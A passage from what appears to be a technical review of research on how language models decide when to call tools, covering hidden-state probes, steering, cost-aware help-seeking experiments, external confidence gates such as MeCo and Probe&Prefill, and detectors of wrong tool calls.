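The tracing step favours that conclusion because the researchers trained the probe to match the need labels, then treated its output as what the model knows. If the probe were perfect, every mismatch would count as a failure to act, whatever the model itself could detect. A classifier without access to the model's hidden states could produce the same pattern. In arithmetic, for example, 867 × 671 is visibly harder than 21 + 59, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the expression itself shows the difficulty. They didn't compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, so the "knowing" may be no more than recognising hard problems.

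The right angles between the probes are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose one number in the hidden state encodes need, another encodes whether the request sounds like an instruction to act, and the model's calls follow the second. A need probe would have weights (1, 0) and a call probe (0, 1), giving a cosine of 0. That cosine would add nothing to the table, which already showed that the calls don't follow need. As Ying and colleagues pointed out, ordinary cosine similarity also doesn't account for how the numbers in a hidden state vary together. The paper doesn't include a run with shuffled labels, which would have shown how small the cosine gets by chance.

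The Qwen models' two directions are more similar in the middle layers than at the end. The labels can't explain this difference, because they are the same at every layer.

In the most useful control, the researchers forced a tool call on held-out questions whenever the need probe predicted that one was needed, and blocked it otherwise. The "never calling" column below is an added comparison, based on the share of questions in each full dataset that needed a tool.

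| Model and task | Mismatch, model decides | Mismatch, never calling | Mismatch, probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

Taking the calculator away would achieve most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, but almost none of it for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's hidden states therefore contain useful information about whether the tool is needed, and the probe can use this information even though the model's own decisions don't reflect it. The experiment doesn't show whether the information is specific to the model or depends only on the question.

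The researchers also pushed hidden states along the call direction in two models. This steering corrected 66% to 100% of the mismatched decisions, so the call direction can control calls. They didn't steer along the need direction, arguing that nobody can observe a model's internal judgement. But calls are observable, so if steering along the need direction left the call rate unchanged, that would be good evidence that the model's judgement of need is disconnected from its calls.

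When asked directly whether a tool was necessary, the models gave yes-or-no answers that correlated at best weakly with true need (−0.04 to 0.23). Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to every TruthfulQA question. Asking first also changed whether the models later called a tool for 18% to 49% of questions.

### What the call decision responds to

Changing a single verb in a prompt can change whether a model calls a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built 500 pairs of prompts in which such a change flipped the decision. Qwen3-8B tends to call a coding tool when asked to "write" a function, but to reply in text when asked to "discuss" the same function.

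The steering vector was the average difference between the two hidden states at layer 24. Adding it produced a call on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it removed the call from every "write" prompt. In long customer-service conversations with many tools, subtracting the vector stopped 37% of calls, and adding it triggered a call on 70% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

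The prompt itself made calling a tool the strong default. With a neutral verb, the average probability of a call was 0.85, mostly because the prompt included a template for writing tool calls. Verbs such as "discuss" activated features that worked against this default and lowered the probability to 0.004. This resembles the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that the default here is to call a tool.

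A model can reasonably choose not to run a tool when the user asks for a discussion, but it can make this choice from the type of request alone, without estimating whether it could do the task unaided. The decision can also form very early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe can sometimes predict a reasoning model's tool call before the model has written any reasoning.

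There is some evidence that a model's knowledge affects whether it calls a tool. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Qwen3-4B answered only 29% of questions about obscure subjects correctly but almost never searched. Its tendency to call the search tool hardly varied with the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. When the researchers steered it towards calling tools, however, the new searches were concentrated on less popular subjects. The steering was the same for every question, so something in the model must have made it more likely to trigger a search on unfamiliar subjects. Popularity is only a rough measure of what the model knows, but this result fits a weak connection between knowledge and tool calls better than no connection.

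Accuracy rose to 56% at about 1.1 searches per question. This is weak evidence of how well the model chose when to search, because the test questions came from the least popular tenth of the dataset, where searching every time would also help.

### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues add *affordability* to need and utility as a factor in deciding whether to call a tool. A call is affordable if its gain justifies the resources it uses. If only K calls are allowed, the best policy uses them on the K questions where they help most.

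They measured need and utility by running each model without the tool and then with a forced call. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needed help describing 350 of 500 entities from real chat logs. Searching improved 44% of those descriptions and made 32% of the other 150 worse. Asked about "Sky Blue", the model gave a fully accurate description of the colour from memory. After a search, it described Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and its factuality score fell from 1 to 0.58.

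The models' own tool-use policies were often crude. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched on this task and scored 0.70, but it would have scored 0.83 by searching every time. Llama-3.2-3B always searched. On GSM-Hard, a set of maths word problems with large numbers, forcing the models to use a calculator lowered the scores of six of the seven, yet Gemma 3 27B called the calculator on 94% of problems.

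Stronger models have this problem too. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 without searching and 0.57 when forced to search every time. When it could choose whether to search, it searched on 49% of the questions and scored 0.66. A policy that chose with hindsight when to search did so on 11% of the questions and scored 0.76.

To test affordability, Wu and colleagues gave the models a total budget of $10,000 and varied the price of a call. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still overspent. When the prompt left out the number of calls remaining, none stayed within budget. The models also seemed poor at saving calls for the questions that would benefit most, partly because of the test's design. They saw one question at a time, and the analysis kept their first K calls, so even a model that judged utility well couldn't have known which questions were coming.

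Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they know, which is a different explanation from the knowing-doing gap. They estimated unaided accuracy from 1,024 attempts per maths problem and found that models did not call tools less often as their accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved alone more than 80% of the time, and often made none on problems it almost never solved. But comparing accuracy with calls can't show whether a model misjudged its knowledge or judged it correctly and did not act on that judgement.

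Commercial models differ in whether they call tools more often on problems they usually can't solve alone. On grade school maths, GPT-5.2 called a code interpreter 0.10 times per problem on the ones it usually solved without it and 0.20 times on the rest. Gemini 3 called it at nearly the same rate on both groups, 0.86 and 0.88 times per problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 called it more often on the problems it usually solved alone, 0.44 times against 0.33.

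### Help with a stated price

In these experiments, the researchers have to infer what a call is worth to the model. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by stating the scoring rules in the prompt. Seven open models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU. For each question, a model could pick one of four answers or consult an expert. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, but consulting the expert also carried a fixed penalty and a penalty for waiting.

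The 54 conditions combined three expert accuracies (60%, 80% and 95%), three fees (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and six waiting costs, from 0 to 1.5. The researchers measured each model's confidence in a separate prompt that didn't mention the expert, and calibrated it on other questions. The model should then consult when

confidence < expert accuracy − fee − waiting cost

This is the rule p < a − c from the first section, with the cost c split into a fee and a waiting cost. With an 80% accurate expert, a fee of 0.1 and a waiting cost of 0.1, consulting earns 0.60 points on average, so a model with 55% confidence gains 0.05 by asking and one with 75% confidence loses 0.15. If the waiting cost rises to 1.5, even a correct expert answer earns 1 − 0.1 − 1.5 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 points for a wrong answer given without asking. Asking then lowers the score whatever the model's confidence.

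At that waiting cost, the seven models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Their responses to smaller changes were also far from the rule:

| Change in the terms | Change in asking under the rule | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 | −10.1 to −15.6 points | −0.6 to +14.4 points |
| Free expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% | +42.0 to +72.4 points | −4.3 to +5.6 points |

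Yet the models did ask more often when they were less confident. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. The link remained in all seven models after the researchers adjusted for the 54 conditions. A rise in confidence from 50% to 73% reduced the odds of asking by 40% to 75%, depending on the model. This agrees with what Kumaran and colleagues found for abstention.

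You and colleagues chose the seven models partly because each asked for free help between 5% and 95% of the time. A broader comparison covered 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest penalty for waiting, 28 of them clearly asked more than 5% of the time and 16 clearly asked more than half the time, so the fault is common but not universal. The ranking of models is approximate because response formats varied and some models answered only 100 questions at each penalty level.

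### Where the calculation breaks down

To see why the models ignored the cost, You and colleagues removed the knowledge questions and tested only the arithmetic. All seven models could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where always picking the same action would score 50%. When the prompt supplied the expected score of each action, this rose to 83.4% to 99.7%. The models can compare two scores but have trouble calculating them.

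The test format makes that failure less surprising. The researchers switched off reasoning and read each decision from the first token, so a model had to do the subtraction and the comparison without writing out any steps. A model that reasons first might do better.

Poor arithmetic can't explain everything, though. Adding a price often made models ask the expert more, perhaps because any extra text about the expert draws attention to that option. In five of the seven models, stating that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased asking by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points, although the wait carried no penalty. Reminding models to maximise their expected score didn't remove the problem. On another set of questions, supplying confidence and the expected score of consulting lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points.

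The researchers also looked for the effect inside these three models by copying a hidden state from a prompt with one set of terms into a prompt with the same question but different terms. They compared the result with that of random changes of equal size. In 18 of 36 comparisons, copying shifted the preference for asking as expected in both directions. Information about the terms therefore influences the decision in at least some cases, but not always in the way the scoring rules require.

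### Fine-tuning and external routing

Training helped with part of the problem. You et al. fine-tuned three of the models in three ways, using targets based on the original model's confidence and the stated terms. They measured regret, which is the expected score of the better action minus the expected score of the chosen action. In the example where asking was worth 0.60 and the model's confidence was 0.55, answering alone would have a regret of 0.05.

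Average regret fell by 59% to 87% on new questions with similar terms, from 0.100–0.129 points to 0.016–0.041. Much of this improvement may come from a general change in how often the model asks, rather than from learning to weigh the costs. In one control run, the researchers shifted the displayed terms so that they no longer matched the training targets. Regret still fell by 56% in Qwen3-4B, compared with 80% for their main method on that model.

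The trained models also became less consistent. The researchers compared decisions within sets of three conditions, where consulting had the same expected score but different accuracies and costs. The three decisions differed in 5% to 10% of sets before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards. Part of this increase may be harmless, because a model that makes the same choice under all terms is perfectly consistent. In the control run with shifted terms, the decisions differed in fewer than 1% of sets. But a model that applied the rule correctly would also be consistent, so the fine-tuned models had not fully learned it.

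In the last experiment, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions, with Qwen3-32B as an expert that was 64% accurate. A program, instead of the models, then chose between the two stored answers using the expected-score rule. Its choices scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own.

The program's main version used each model's calibrated verbal confidence on each question. A simpler version used only the model's average accuracy on other questions, and it scored the same or up to 0.011 points higher. The gain therefore came from applying the costs correctly, not from predicting which questions the model would get wrong.

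Question-level confidence could still be useful despite this result. In 7 of the 18 conditions, the costs were so large that the rule gave the same answer at any confidence between 0 and 1. Verbal confidence is also a weak signal, and for one model it was the same on every question. A hidden-state probe might have done better, particularly with costs near the point where the decision changes.

### Sensing, weighing costs or acting

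Models fail most clearly at weighing costs. The models tested by You and colleagues were given the terms, and their confidence was reasonably well calibrated, but they barely responded to the expert's accuracy and often responded to the price in the wrong direction. The budget experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest the same failure with real tools.

Models partly fail to sense their uncertainty, and how badly depends on the task. Whether a model needs a tool is fairly easy to read from its hidden states on arithmetic, where the difficulty is visible in the problem, and harder on factual questions. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict this need on three search tasks and got AUROCs from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.88, so some models had hardly any signal to act on.

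Models seem able to call tools. They write well-formed calls, and shifting their activations slightly along one direction makes them do so on demand. But their decision to call a tool depends heavily on the prompt's wording and the default it sets, and only weakly on confidence. Karpathy's phrase "not currently wired up" is therefore too strong for these models. Even with a stronger connection, they would still call tools at the wrong level of confidence unless training or an outside program also accounted for the downsides of calling a tool and of answering without one.

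## Using the signal through a controller outside the model

Models weigh the costs of a tool call badly, but developers can leave that job to a separate program called a gate. The gate computes a confidence score and compares it with a threshold, then either lets the model answer or calls the tool. The program that chose between stored answers in the experiment by You and colleagues was a simple gate. A gate can apply the costs exactly, so its success depends on the quality of the score and the choice of threshold.

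### Moving the threshold over 100 questions

Suppose a gate scores each question by how likely the model is to fail without the tool, and the scores are well calibrated. Out of 100 questions, 40 have a score of 0.1, 20 have 0.4, 20 have 0.6 and 20 have 0.9. On its own, the model gets 36, 12, 8 and 2 of these right. With the tool, it gets 80% right in every group. Lowering the threshold sends more questions to the tool. The last two columns subtract the cost of the calls, measured in right answers:

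| Call the tool if the score is above | Calls | Right answers | Net score at 0.1 per call | Net score at 0.3 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never) | 0 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 76 | 68 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 84 | 78 | 66 |
| 0 (always) | 100 | 80 | 70 | 50 |

The first 20 calls add 14 right answers, the next 20 add 8, and the next 20 add 4. The last 40 lose 4, because the model is right 90% of the time on those questions and the tool only 80%. The best threshold is 0.3 when the penalty per call is 0.1 and 0.5 when it is 0.3, which matches the rule p < a − c.

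Forty calls on randomly chosen questions would give about 67 right answers instead of 80, so good ranking adds about 13 right answers. In practice the scores are rarely this well calibrated and the tool's accuracy varies, so developers usually try several thresholds on labelled questions and keep the one that works best.

### Simple scores and elaborate ones

Early controllers used token probabilities to decide when to search. FLARE (2023) checks the probabilities as the model writes, searches when one falls below a threshold, and has the model rewrite its response using the results. A low probability can reflect uncertainty about wording, so DRAGIN (2024) ignores common words such as "the". It also uses the model's attention weights to decide what to search for. SeaKR (2024) instead compares the hidden states from several sampled answers and searches if they differ too much.

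A controller can also use token probabilities to decide when to give a model other kinds of help. In *TAPS* (2025), Taktasheva and Dalton had models turn requests into API calls, which are structured commands to other software. If the model's confidence in its draft is below a threshold set on validation data, a tool adds labels to the user's stored preferences and the model tries again. Labelling the preferences for every request made 16% to 28% of the drafts worse, depending on the model, so labelling only when confidence is low could improve accuracy as well as save work.

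More elaborate gates aren't clearly better at judging when to search. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge*, compared eight published search systems with 27 general-purpose uncertainty scores. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One of the simplest scores is maximum entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are at each position in the answer and takes the highest value. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of searches per question in brackets:

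| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 31.8% (0) |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1.00) | 61.0% (1.00) | 37.4% (1.00) |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6% (0.73) | 65.0% (0.22) | 37.6% (0.95) |
| FLARE | 45.0% (2.07) | 64.8% (1.39) | 42.4% (2.85) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% (2.24) | 66.6% (2.06) | 45.6% (2.92) |

On TriviaQA, always searching was less accurate than never searching. The entropy gate was more accurate than both, with about one search for every five questions. DRAGIN was slightly more accurate than the gate but searched nine times as often.

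DRAGIN's large lead on 2WikiMultihopQA probably doesn't come from identifying when a search is needed. Its uncertainty score had an AUROC of only 0.46 for predicting which of the dataset's questions the model would get wrong. These questions need facts from more than one page, and DRAGIN searched about three times per question. IRCoT, which keeps searching until the model's reasoning reaches an answer, scored 45.4% without measuring uncertainty.

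SeaKR gave the best evidence for using hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.77 on SQuAD and 0.78 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.74 and 0.72 for average token entropy. But on 2WikiMultihopQA its AUROC was only 0.37, compared with 0.68 for average token entropy. It also needed 10 to 15 model calls per question.

A gate that reads a drafted answer adds computation that is easy to overlook, because the model has to write the draft before the gate can decide whether to search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the entropy gate doubled the number of model calls to avoid 5% of the searches, so searching every time would have been better. The call counts also seem to leave out the extra samples that some of the other uncertainty scores need. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues moved gates to a new dataset, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the gates tended to search more often.

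### MeCo

A probe on the prompt or the first word of the response avoids the cost of a full draft. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, built such a gate, called MeCo. They extracted its direction in four steps:

1. Another language model wrote questions along with "Yes" or "No" answers about whether an assistant would need a tool, each with a short explanation.
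2. The researchers showed the model each question and answer under two instructions. One described an assistant with "strong meta-cognition" that knows its own limits, and the other described an assistant that is often unaware of them.
3. After each token of the answer, they subtracted the hidden state under one instruction from the hidden state under the other. They reversed the sign of every other difference, so that the next step would not remove the contrast as part of the average.
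4. Principal component analysis found the direction along which these differences varied most.

Each token supplies a pair of hidden states, so fewer than ten questions are enough for 256 pairs. But no step tests whether the model can answer the questions. The direction captures the contrast between two descriptions of an assistant, and Li and colleagues found afterwards that it helped separate good decisions from bad ones.

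The model first outputs "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool. MeCo then scores that word by how far its hidden state, taken from one layer near the output, lies along the direction. The two words typically have different scores, so each has its own threshold, fitted on labelled examples. MeCo reverses a "Yes" that scores below its threshold or a "No" that scores above its threshold.

On the Metatool benchmark, Llama-3-8B's own answers matched the labels 58.3% of the time. Putting a threshold on the output probability of "Yes" raised this to 62.7%, and MeCo raised it to 74.0%. MeCo's advantage was much smaller when the prompt included reasons for using tools and five examples, with scores of 61.9%, 63.5% and 65.0%, respectively. Fine-tuning the model on 4,000 tool decisions helped more than MeCo, raising the model's own answers to 80.8% with the short prompt. Adding MeCo to the fine-tuned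 model gained only 1.5 points.

On the six tool tasks in a benchmark that Li and colleagues built, MeCo beat the probability threshold in 23 of 24 comparisons before fine-tuning and 18 of 24 after. The gap was small on a separate set of questions about whether to search, where Llama-3-8B scored 63% unaided, 75% with the probability threshold and 76% with MeCo.

These scores measure agreement with labels, and the labels are the same for every model. The search questions were about either recent news or well-known facts, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun, so the topic alone nearly determines the label. Some labels are also doubtful. In one of the Metatool examples in the prompt, a question about the current weather in London is labeled as not needing a tool. The experiments never ran the tools, so they don't show whether MeCo leads to better answers.

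### When2Tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, measured both the decisions and the final answers. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments, each with its own tools and three levels of difficulty. It covers three kinds of need, with examples such as these:

| Why the model may need a tool | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation is too large | 20 + 20 | 39006255142 × 342002902703 − 702386298 |
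| The model may not know the fact | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented treaty |
| There are too many steps to follow reliably | The output of a one-line program | The output of a loop that runs 111 times |

Each kind has five environments for single tasks and one for three-step tasks in which each step depends on the one before. There are 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks. Without tools, the six models tested averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones.

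With tools available and no special instruction, the models made about one to two calls per task, including many on easy tasks. The researchers first tried to reduce this with prompts. Telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly saved 0.84 calls per easy task and 0.48 per hard task, but accuracy fell by 14.5 points on the easy tasks and 20.3 on the hard ones. That is a loss of about 17 points per saved call on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, whereas a good policy would cut the calls that contribute least to accuracy.

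Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting helped the Qwen models somewhat, but hard tasks still suffered most. The Llama models' accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, because they described their plan to call a tool and then never wrote a valid call. Sun and colleagues think this shows that the models can't express what their hidden states contain. But a model that announces a tool call and gets the format wrong may have correctly judged that it needed the tool.

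### Probe&Prefill

The researchers' own gate, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe described in the first section, with its AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. It works as follows:

1. As the model reads the prompt, the probe, which was trained on 900 tasks, turns the hidden states into a number z.
2. The program converts z into an estimated need for a tool, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/2)). Dividing by 2 makes extreme estimates less common.
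3. If p is below the threshold τ, the program starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the response with "I need to use a tool for this question."
4. The model continues from that sentence, and it can still do the opposite.

The probe adds less than a millisecond. Raising τ reduces tool calls (one sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its rule and results both support this reading). For Qwen3-4B, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced calls on 2,250 single-step tasks from 2,216 to 657 and accuracy from 91.1% to 74.7%. At τ = 0.3, the model made 19% fewer calls than with no gate and was slightly more accurate.

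At τ = 0.5, the gate cut calls by 38% on average across the six models, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The best prompt with a similar loss of accuracy cut calls by only 4.2%. (The project page for *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* gives an older figure of 48%, which seems to be the saving of 0.48 calls per task read as a percentage.) The averages hide large differences between models:

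| Model | Accuracy, no gate | Accuracy, τ = 0.5 | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | −34% |

Llama-3.3-70B's improvement probably has little to do with the probe. Its accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% and its calls hardly changed across thresholds, so which of the two sentences it received made little difference. The improvement may have come from having any such sentence at the start. Excluding this model, the average loss of accuracy would be about 3 points.

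A stricter version forces the response to begin as either a tool call or a final answer. This made the Llama models follow the gate. With τ = 0.3, Llama-3.1-8B made 20% fewer calls than with no gate and lost only 1.6 points. Qwen models usually did better with the sentence, perhaps because they could override the probe when it was wrong.

In tests on Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues also kept the two sentences but replaced the probe with other scores. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy. A score based on asking the model whether it could solve the task gave 87.1%, and the probability that its first token would open a tool call gave 85.6%. Verbal confidence was hard to use because so many tasks received the same score. Unlike the other scores, the probe had the advantage of using 900 labelled tasks.

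Fine-tuning on those tasks, a more direct alternative, didn't reliably reduce calls. It raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in three models but saved a substantial number of calls in only one. Training Qwen3-4B on a larger set of 6,000 examples made no real difference to the number of calls.

### The Search-o1 test

When2Tool's tasks are artificial, so the researchers also tried the gate on six question-answering datasets from Search-o1, a framework in which models search while they reason. They trained a new probe for Qwen3-4B on half the questions from each dataset and tested it on the other half (250 questions for each of five datasets and 63 for the sixth). On 2WikiMultihopQA, searches fell by 56% and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. On HotpotQA, searches fell by 50% and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. Searches fell less on TriviaQA (20%) and Natural Questions (6%), and accuracy dropped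 by 0.4 and 2.8 points respectively.

These results are less impressive than they look. The model normally searched about three times per question on HotpotQA, and still 1.6 times with the gate, so most of the saving must come from fewer repeated searches rather than from answering known questions without a search. Just telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut searches by 54% on HotpotQA without changing accuracy. The gate's extra 2.8 points of accuracy amount to seven questions, and the researchers picked its best threshold after seeing the test results.

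### Self-knowledge or visible difficulty

When2Tool's hard tasks contain operands in the billions or trillions, invented names and made-up ciphers, so the text alone may reveal the need for a tool. That would weaken the claim in the paper's title that the models "already know" when to call tools.

The probe detects more than the difficulty level, since its AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within a single level. However, each level mixes tasks from 15 environments, and a model that can easily name the capital of France may fail to compute an easy hash (a digital fingerprint for text). A probe that only recognised the type of task could therefore do well within a level.

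Sun and colleagues trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones without using the model's own results. At a similar number of calls, the gate was right on 82.2% of tasks with this probe and 84.8% with the original. Labels based on the model's own failures seem to help, but the second probe was also trained on a third fewer examples and no medium tasks. The researchers say this result doesn't rule out surface cues.

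The transfer results give some further support. A probe trained on three of the five environments for each kind of need worked about as well as one trained on all five. But the test included the three training environments, and hard tasks in the other two look hard in similar ways. Using the When2Tool probe on the Search-o1 questions without retraining was a better test. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.84 for probes trained on each dataset. These are ordinary trivia questions, so the probe must have learned something more general than how to spot huge numbers.

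That could still be a general signal of which questions are hard. Seo and colleagues' text-only classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on other question sets, almost the same range. Nobody has run such a classifier on When2Tool, or tried to predict one model's failures there from another model's hidden states. So far, the results show that a probe can predict when a tool would be useful, but not that it detects the model's knowledge of itself. This matters less for a gate than for Karpathy's claim, since a gate reduces tool calls either way. If the question text is enough for these predictions, developers could also build gates for commercial models whose hidden states they can't read.

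### Confidence that a drafted call is correct

A model can be right to call a tool but write the call incorrectly. For example, an agent asked to remove a file called "slash.txt" needs a tool, but a badly written command could delete everything on the disk. A gate for this problem checks the drafted call to determine whether to run it. Here, high confidence is a reason to use the tool, whereas in the gates above it was a reason to answer without one.

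*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) introduces model-internal confidence estimators (MICE), which estimate the chance that a drafted tool call is correct. After the model writes a call, the method converts each earlier layer's hidden states into text as if that layer were the last one. Early layers produce gibberish, and later ones come closer to the final call. A separate language model measures how similar each layer's text is to the final call, and a small classifier combines these similarities with the call's output probability to produce the confidence score. The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually may be more reliable than one that changes sharply in the last few layers.

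To decide whether to run the call, the gate also needs to know how bad a mistake would be. Let a correct call earn 1, a wrong call earn a negative amount f, and no call earn 0. If the call has a probability p of being correct, running it earns p + (1 − p)f on average. The gate should run it when this is above zero, which means when

p > −f / (1 − f)

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong call does as much harm as a correct one does good (f = −1), and 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm (f = −9). The value of a call with an 80% chance of being correct averages 0.6 in the first case and −1.0 in the second. Subramani and colleagues call the average result of following this rule *expected tool-calling utility*.

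They tested three small Llama models on 750 requests that involved 50 different APIs. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Confidence score | Low risk (f = −1/9) | Medium risk (f = −1) | High risk (f = −9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Output probability, recalibrated | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

The unadjusted output probability was overconfident, so a gate using it lost utility when mistakes were heavily penalized. Recalibrating the probability with a histogram fixed the overconfidence, but the gate then gained no utility at high risk. MICE was about as well calibrated as the recalibrated score but better at distinguishing good calls from bad ones, so a gate using it could safely run a few more calls.

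The gains are real but small. Both gates scored 0.356 at low risk, which suggests that they ran every call. If so, about 42% of the calls were correct, and a perfect gate would earn 0.42 at every risk level. The output probability was the most important input to MICE. On APIs it had not seen in training, MICE did no better than recalibrated output probabilities.

### Detectors of wrong tool calls

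*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) treats wrong tool calls as a kind of hallucination and trains a classifier to detect them. The classifier uses the model's last-layer activations at the tool's name, across its arguments and at the closing bracket. A call was labelled wrong if the tool name or arguments differed from those in the reference call. The classifier's accuracy was 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

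Asking the model for the same call three times and checking whether the answers agreed was more accurate, at about 94% to 95%, but took several times as much compute. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most calls are correct. For the Qwen model, the reported figures imply that about 11% of the calls were wrong, so approving every call would be right about 89% of the time. That is better than the classifier, if the classifier was tested on the same mix of calls.

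A later paper, *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (2026), reached the opposite conclusion about repeated sampling. In it, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues tested seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that output probabilities and agreement among five samples had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62. For GPT-OSS-20B, Healy and colleagues found that disagreement among samples caught 79% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms, which implies an AUROC of at least about 0.89. The choice of measure therefore can't explain the conflict, which must come from the models, the data or the way each team sampled and compared the calls.

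In the later comparison, the best detector varied with model size. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a probe on attention patterns narrowly beat one on hidden states, at 0.957 against 0.947. At 8 billion parameters, a method that tracks how attention changes across the layers was best, at 0.888. At 14 billion, the attention probe was best again, at 0.917. Combining attention with hidden states never helped. Noël and colleagues recommend choosing the detector to suit the model's depth and type of attention. Because the comparison covered few models and the gaps were small, some of this pattern could be due to chance or to differences between model families.

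The threshold may also need to change with the subject. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B got 21.7% of its calls wrong on mixed topics and 61.3% wrong on finance. A score calibrated on the mixed topics could greatly overestimate the chance that a finance call is correct.

A program can catch some wrong calls without a confidence score. For example, it can catch a call to a tool that doesn't exist by checking the name against the list of available tools. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, found no such errors in 2,599 calls from five Claude 4 models, while the rate among Qwen3 models reached 1.87%. Calls with a valid tool and plausible but wrong arguments are harder to catch, because they pass every check on their form.

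## Training on examples of what the model does and does not know

Developers can train the model to make this decision itself instead of putting a gate outside it. They usually ask the model many questions, several times each, and label a question "known" if the answers are mostly right and "unknown" if they are mostly wrong. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer the known questions and to decline or search on the unknown ones. The labels should come from the model being trained, because models differ in which questions they answer correctly.

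### Labels from the model's own answers

Meta used a version of this recipe for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six steps:

1. Take a passage from the model's original training text.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
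5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training answer.

In his lecture, Karpathy illustrated the procedure with an article about the ice hockey goaltender Dominik Hasek. Suppose the question is how many Stanley Cups Hasek won, and the article says two. If the model keeps giving other numbers, the question goes into the training data with a reply such as "I don't know". If the model keeps answering "two", the question needs no refusal. A vague reply such as "he had a successful career" doesn't lead to a refusal either, because it makes no specific claim. The article comes from text the model has already seen, so a wrong answer means the model failed to recall the fact or never learned it properly.

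Zhang, Diao and colleagues had used a simpler version in *R-Tuning* (2023). They asked the model each question once and compared its answer with an answer key. They then trained it on the correct answer to every question, adding "I am sure" if its own answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. This still trained the model to give answers it didn't know, but also to say that it was unsure of them.

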